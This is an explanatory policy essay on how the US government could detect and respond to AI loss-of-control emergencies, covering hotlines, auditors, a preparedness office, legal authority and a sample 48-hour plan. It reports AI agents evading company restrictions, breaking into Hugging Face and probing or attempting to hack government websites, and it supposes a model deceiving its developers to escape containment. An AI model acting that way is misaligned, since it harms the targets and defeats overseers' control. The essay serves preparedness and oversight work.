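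Researchers will talk about sensitive subjects under the right conditions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, including several with scientists then working at frontier companies. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and the interviewers promised anonymity. The British institute has also paid for interviews on the automation of AI research, which the research organisation Epoch AI conducted and described in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*.

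These interviewers mostly wanted to know what researchers expected to happen in the field. A government official would want to know what happened inside the company last week, which an employee may have promised not to discuss. Protecting the employee's anonymity would also make it harder to act on the answer, since asking the company about a specific incident may reveal who reported it.

A hotline lets an employee report a concern without waiting for the next interview. Wasil and colleagues say the government could create a new one or add trained staff to an existing line, such as the FBI's internet crime centre or the incident-reporting service of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But a hotline only helps if somebody already thinks the matter is serious enough to call. The OpenAI team that saw the first signs in May would have had to call about behaviour whose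 significance the company's own security leaders had not grasped by July.

The June 2026 order also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where officials and companies cooperate to find and fix software flaws. The clearinghouse could help after an agent discovers a new way into a system, but it does not cover reports from employees worried about a model.

Employees who report a threat also need protection. Wasil and colleagues cite Right to Warn, a 2024 initiative by former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, who argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. An employee who reports a dangerous but legal model may therefore have no protection, and may also be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

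California and New York have begun to fill this gap with laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's law, signed in September 2025, protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days.

Most of California's categories of incident require actual harm, often death or injury. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The reports go to the state, and federal officials would depend on it to pass them on. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect workers nationwide who report serious dangers from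 AI, even when no law has been broken. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, which could remove state protections before federal ones exist.

### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded auditors would not have to wait for someone to report a threat. Wasil and colleagues describe government auditors who would attend meetings and interview staff at companies whose systems matter to national security. The model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work full time at nuclear power plants. An auditor at OpenAI in early July could have asked why a service had failed and what the agents had been doing with it, which would have been more useful than another report on the company's plans.

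By late 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to admit four outside assessors. These arrangements resemble the 2024 proposal in form, but the auditors are private and the companies admit them by agreement. Wasil and colleagues wanted auditors who would work for the government, and whose first duty would therefore be to warn it.

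At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, wrote a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. That choice is defensible because those days included much of the attack. But it excluded late May, when employees saw the first signs, and 5 July, when the security team failed to recognise their importance. OpenAI disclosed both failures itself, but a government inspector could have investigated them without the company's consent.

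Private auditors have the advantage of being independent of the government. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool, and the Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, has a similar fear about the current administration. Employees at a company in open dispute with the government may also be franker with a private auditor such as METR than with a federal inspector. A compromise would be to keep private auditors but require them to alert a named federal office if they see certain warning signs, such as an AI agent accessing outside systems, so that the company could not stop the warning.

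### Watching from outside

The last source of warnings is public information. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring forums, newsletters and social media for news of AI breakthroughs, and tracking unusually rapid purchases of AI hardware. In 2026 outside researchers used public data more directly, by looking for traces that the AI agents themselves had left.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, as well as Census Bureau data. The research lab Transluce had found new details of agents' activity on government websites in data on the open web and told the company about them (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found a crude, failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI agents. The department said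 it had found no effect on its website or databases.

Transluce and its partners continued their search using records from a Portuguese web archive and a public website-scanning service. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported that agents had aggressively probed sites belonging to the White House, the Justice Department, several other federal bodies and five states. They also found a failed attempt to hack Canada's national archive, but no case in which agents had obtained non-public information. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had interfered with government websites during testing, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

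These incidents did little apparent damage, but they are awkward for the government because private researchers, working from public archives, found and published attempts on federal websites. Some agencies may have known earlier, since OpenAI said it was notifying the organisations it identified.

Public monitoring usually finds an agent only after it has reached the internet, and the traces do not always show who was running it. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI. Public monitoring also would not reveal a model that was quietly speeding up research inside a company, as in the loss-of-control scenario. But agencies have fuller records of visits to their own websites than a public archive does, and they can search those records without a developer's permission.

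## Who would be told, and what the government could do

Suppose a researcher at the company in the loss-of-control scenario calls a federal hotline. She says that a new model has made AI research about ten times as fast, and that her colleagues would not be able to tell if it were deceiving them. A junior official writes down the warning, but Wasil and colleagues expect it to stall at one of two points on its way to senior officials.

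The junior official may not know which agency is responsible. Nobody has committed a crime or broken into a network, so the call does not clearly belong to the FBI or CISA. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a 2024 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil pointed out that President Biden's executive order left it unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for AI systems that escape control.

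A senior official who receives the warning may still not see the danger. Instructions for making a nerve agent would alarm anyone, but faster AI research sounds like good news for the American economy unless the official sees how it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The Hugging Face attack lends this guess some support. OpenAI's security team failed to recognise the importance of the warning signs in early July 2026, and it knew far more about AI than most officials do. Even a worried official may not know whom to tell.

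### An office like the pandemic office

The paper's main remedy is an AI emergency preparedness office. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in touch with developers, write emergency plans, coordinate other agencies, and alert the president and the national security staff. The junior official could then call a single office whose staff already understood why faster research matters.

The model is the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022 after failures in the COVID-19 response. Its director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics, and the office runs drills and clarifies which agency does what. Goodman reported for CNN that it once had about 20 staff and held regular meetings where agencies shared plans.

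After the change of president, the office had lost all its staff by the end of June 2025, Think Global Health reports, although the law requires the White House to maintain it. The administration appointed a new director, Sara Brenner, in July 2026, according to NOTUS. The office had two staff in 2026, down from 15 in 2024, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The White House says that three of its policy councils handle pandemic preparedness together.

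An AI office set up the same way could end up the same way. Being inside the White House would give it quick access to a president who cares about AI, but a later president could ignore it. Congress can create and fund such an office but cannot easily make a president use it.

The closest thing to the proposed office in late 2026 is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October. (A September executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). A warning that reached Clayton would therefore need few steps to reach the president. But the announcement does not instruct hotline officials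 to contact the task force. Trump has also not said what powers it will have or outlined any specific actions for it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

### Clear duties and enough experts

Wasil and colleagues also want agencies to settle their duties before an emergency, for example by signing memoranda of understanding, as FEMA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done for radiological emergencies. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) more specifically proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and creating a working group on AI and national security under the National Security Council and the White House science office. This division is sensible because CAISI understands the models and the council can bring in the FBI and the military.

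The Super Intelligence Force now overlaps with both. It does not include CISA, which helps victims of cyberattacks, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Because an intelligence chief leads the force, it also raises a worry that Leicht expresses about federal AI policy in general in *Locked Down*, which is that the intelligence agencies alone could end up with power over frontier AI. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies to share that power.

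Clear duties help little unless officials can carry them out. Wasil and colleagues recommend briefings, hearings and training, and they stress that officials need skills in forecasting and threat analysis as well as machine learning. Briefings could fix the second stalling point quickly, because a senior official needs only an hour or two to learn why automated AI research might be dangerous.

Advising on how to contain a particular model requires much rarer knowledge, and most of the people who have it work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, examined how quickly agencies could bring them in. Even the fast hiring routes usually take three to six months, while Wasil and colleagues allow 48 hours for the first response. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and top-level access can take more than a year.

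Other rules further limit which experts the government can bring in. One programme for borrowing outside staff excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get clearances. Others own shares in AI companies, and conflict-of-interest rules might force them to sell the shares before working for the government for a few weeks.

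The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on military reserves. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs, get clearances in advance, train together and report for duty in a crisis. A cheaper option is to keep experts on retainer through existing contracts. Either would help, but in the loss-of-control scenario, the people who best understand the model would still work for the company whose judgment is in doubt.

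Some critics believe the government is losing expertise when it needs more. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding it immediately. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a personnel memo in early 2025 put nearly all of the institute's staff at risk of dismissal because they were probationary employees. The dismissals did not happen, and the institute continues as CAISI, with more work than before. The evidence of decline is much stronger for the pandemic office than for federal AI testing.

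### The first 48 hours

Once senior officials accept that the emergency is real, Wasil and colleagues want the government, within two days, to halt further development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and convene AI and national security experts. The government cannot wait for the experts' advice before securing the weights, because a theft in the meantime would make the halt nearly worthless.

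The paper says that officials may need, before the emergency, both the legal authority to order the halt and practical information such as the location of major data centres. It names no law that would give the government that authority.

Existing laws offer partial substitutes. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their models, as *Neuron Makers* recounts. That Act mainly lets a president prioritize government orders and direct scarce materials, and using it to forbid a company from training its own model would require a very broad reading of it. Emergency economic powers mostly concern dealings with foreigners. Export controls, which took two Anthropic models off the public market in June 2026, restrict who may receive a technology. They could keep a company's foreign employees away from a model, but they would not obviously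 stop its American staff from running it in the United States.

A president could also seize the data centre and let the courts decide later whether that was legal. President Truman seized steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

In practice, then, officials would probably ask the company to stop and put pressure on it if it refused. This might work, since OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch in June when the government asked. But a launch is public, and the executives in the scenario want to keep using a model inside their own company, where officials would struggle to check that they had stopped.

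Dario Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for a law that would let the government block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period suits the loss-of-control scenario because officials would have months to examine the model before the research sped up. Unlike a halt at a single company, it would also bind the competitors that the fictional executives fear.

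### Nationalise, negotiate or race

The later steps would take weeks to years, and Wasil and colleagues present them as speculation. They expect the government to conclude that systems able to cause an intelligence explosion are too dangerous for private companies to develop, because companies cannot protect the weights from foreign states or ignore their competitors. The United States would then probably nationalise this kind of AI development and approach China.

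If China were willing and each side could check the other's compliance, a treaty could limit the most dangerous systems, and one international project might do the remaining research slowly. Otherwise, the United States would run its own project and restrict China's access to chips and research insights. "AI Emergency Preparedness" acknowledges that the resulting race might leave scientists too little time to learn how to build such systems safely.

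On this second path, a national laboratory racing China would have the same reason as the company's executives for refusing to slow down. Nationalisation would end the contest between American companies and probably improve security, but it would not make the system any easier to control. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing. It would also have the Department of Energy study options for handling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

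A treaty would depend on verification, which is also weak. According to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, no US agency can confirm where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The US government would therefore find it very hard to prove to China that American companies had stopped, even if they had.

Wasil and colleagues suggest more modest international steps for now: unofficial talks between experts, agreed red lines, and a fast way for governments to warn each other. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA 2026). But these governments already share intelligence, and the guidance does not create an emergency channel. CNAS would include adversaries in talks on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen. That seems right, because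 an agent could copy itself to a server in any country, and American officials would need to know right away whom to call there.

### What a plan would look like

A preparedness plan sets out in advance what officials should do in a particular emergency. Wasil and colleagues suggest including a trigger, a simple flowchart, instructions for the most important actions, and contact details for people at AI companies, computing providers and security agencies. Their example is the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which helps firefighters in the first minutes after a spill of dangerous chemicals.

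"AI Emergency Preparedness" does not include such a plan, so the one below is an illustration for the loss-of-control scenario. Most of its measures come from the paper, but the timings are invented.

| Time | Action | What officials must arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests suggest that a model makes AI research ten times as fast and can break out of its containment | Agreed tests, and a duty to report the results |
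| Hours 0–3 | The hotline official calls the preparedness office, which checks the report with an embedded auditor | Names and night-time phone numbers |
| Hours 3–6 | The office alerts the president's national security adviser | A one-page explanation of why fast AI research is a threat |
| Hours 6–12 | The company cuts the data centre's outside connections and stops the model's research, and the computing provider confirms it | Legal authority, or the company's written agreement |
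| Hours 12–24 | Security staff restrict access to the weights, look for copies elsewhere and preserve the records | Technical staff with clearances |
| Hours 24–48 | Experts advise whether to extend the halt, and diplomats warn other governments | A list of available experts and foreign contacts |

A small team could prepare most of this in a few months, but not the legal authority. Without that authority, the plan works only if the company agrees at hour six.

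The trigger is also hard to define. Estimates of how much a model speeds up research are rough, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. A sensitive trigger would cause false alarms. If officials assessed 20 harmless models a year and the trigger fired wrongly for 5% of them, they would needlessly stop about one company's research each year. Two triggers would work better than one. The lower one could alert officials and start the checks, and only the higher one would halt research.

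Somani and colleagues give developers more of the work than the 2024 paper does. They want companies to write and rehearse their own escalation procedures and to have fast ways of containing a system. They also warn that containment may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources, which supports setting the lower trigger early.

Drills would show whether the phone numbers work and whether the official on duty overnight understands the message. In June 2024, a few weeks before the paper appeared, CISA held a tabletop exercise with AI companies, in which participants talked through a security incident involving an AI system. CNAS wants regular exercises that include companies and non-profits, and a formal review after every real incident. The Hugging Face attack would make a good scenario. Officials could receive the clues in the order OpenAI's staff found them, and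 organizers could time how long the officials took to call the right person.

### What federal guidance covers

The government has written more about AI incidents since 2024, though mostly for companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to work with industry to give incident response teams standards, methods and equipment for AI failures.

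In May 2026, two NIST officials outlined how they would do this. Their proposal, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), has two categories. The first covers attacks on AI systems, including the theft of a model. The second covers misuse and malfunction, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. The working definition of the second category requires that an AI system "caused harm", so the loss-of-control scenario would not count as an incident until it was probably too late to stop it.

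October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, is better on this point. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, and the guidance says companies should prepare for near misses too. By this definition, OpenAI would have had an incident in May, when agents got around its restrictions, as well as in July.

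Several of the practices resemble the 2024 paper's recommendations. Under the guidance, companies should write down how they would respond to defined scenarios, score the severity of incidents, run drills, build ways to shut agents down quickly, and notify the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the government's most detailed on securing the environments where developers test models. The guidance is voluntary, and a common scale for scoring severity has yet to be developed.

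The definition also leaves out much of what worried Wasil and colleagues. It excludes a model that speeds up research tenfold on its developer's instructions and one that helps a terrorist, because both are doing what they were told. The Future Society finds that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. FEMA's preparedness report now mentions AI as a hazard, but that alone doesn't give anyone a plan for responding.

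The country has a plan for cyberattacks, which shows what is missing for AI. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016, and CISA released a draft update in December 2024. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the draft grades incidents from level zero ("white") to level five ("black"), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The FBI investigates and counters the threat, CISA helps the victims, and a coordination group runs the federal operation in a major incident.

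This plan could cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital or a power company. The agencies also act quickly on attacks by people who use AI. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about tools that let attackers run AI agents against many targets at once, and the next day the FBI promoted its own six-step guidance (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). But if a dangerous model has not yet attacked anyone, CISA has no victim to help, and it is not obvious which colour on the scale would apply.

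### The cost to innovation

Wasil and colleagues argue that the government can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation" while the debate over regulation continues. This is close to true for plans, drills, briefings and contact lists, which require public money and a few days of company staff's time. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* adds that such work makes sense whatever one thinks of extreme risks, because even an ordinary AI failure could do a government serious harm.

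The claim does not hold for mandatory air-gapping, which would prevent a company from serving customers online, or for release bans, which would deprive it of whatever outside developers would have built with its model. Even an unused power to halt training would affect investors, who would have to account for the risk that officials might stop an expensive training run partway through.

CNAS makes a better argument for these measures. It compares AI with nuclear power, which the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back for decades, and concludes that managing risks well protects innovation in the long run. On that view, strong measures might be justified despite their drawbacks.

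Improvised measures can also disrupt companies. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models without a published framework that would have let the company predict them. AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* argues that each such intervention sets a precedent that either leads towards a predictable process or makes the next intervention more arbitrary. A published plan with known triggers might therefore disrupt companies less than having no plan.

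The Trump administration prefers working with companies to regulating them, partly because its officials have long been suspicious of warnings about AI. David Sacks described the warnings as part of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The administration also has more practical reasons to cooperate: the companies have most of the expertise, an agreement takes weeks while a law may take years, and AI investment has supported the economy and the stock market.

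On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord along these lines. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says Congress might later turn the steps into law.

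The accord could improve detection, since an auditor may notice what busy engineers miss, but the warning would go to the company's own board. In the loss-of-control scenario, the company's leaders already know about the danger and carry on, so a report to the board would add little unless someone also had to notify the federal government.
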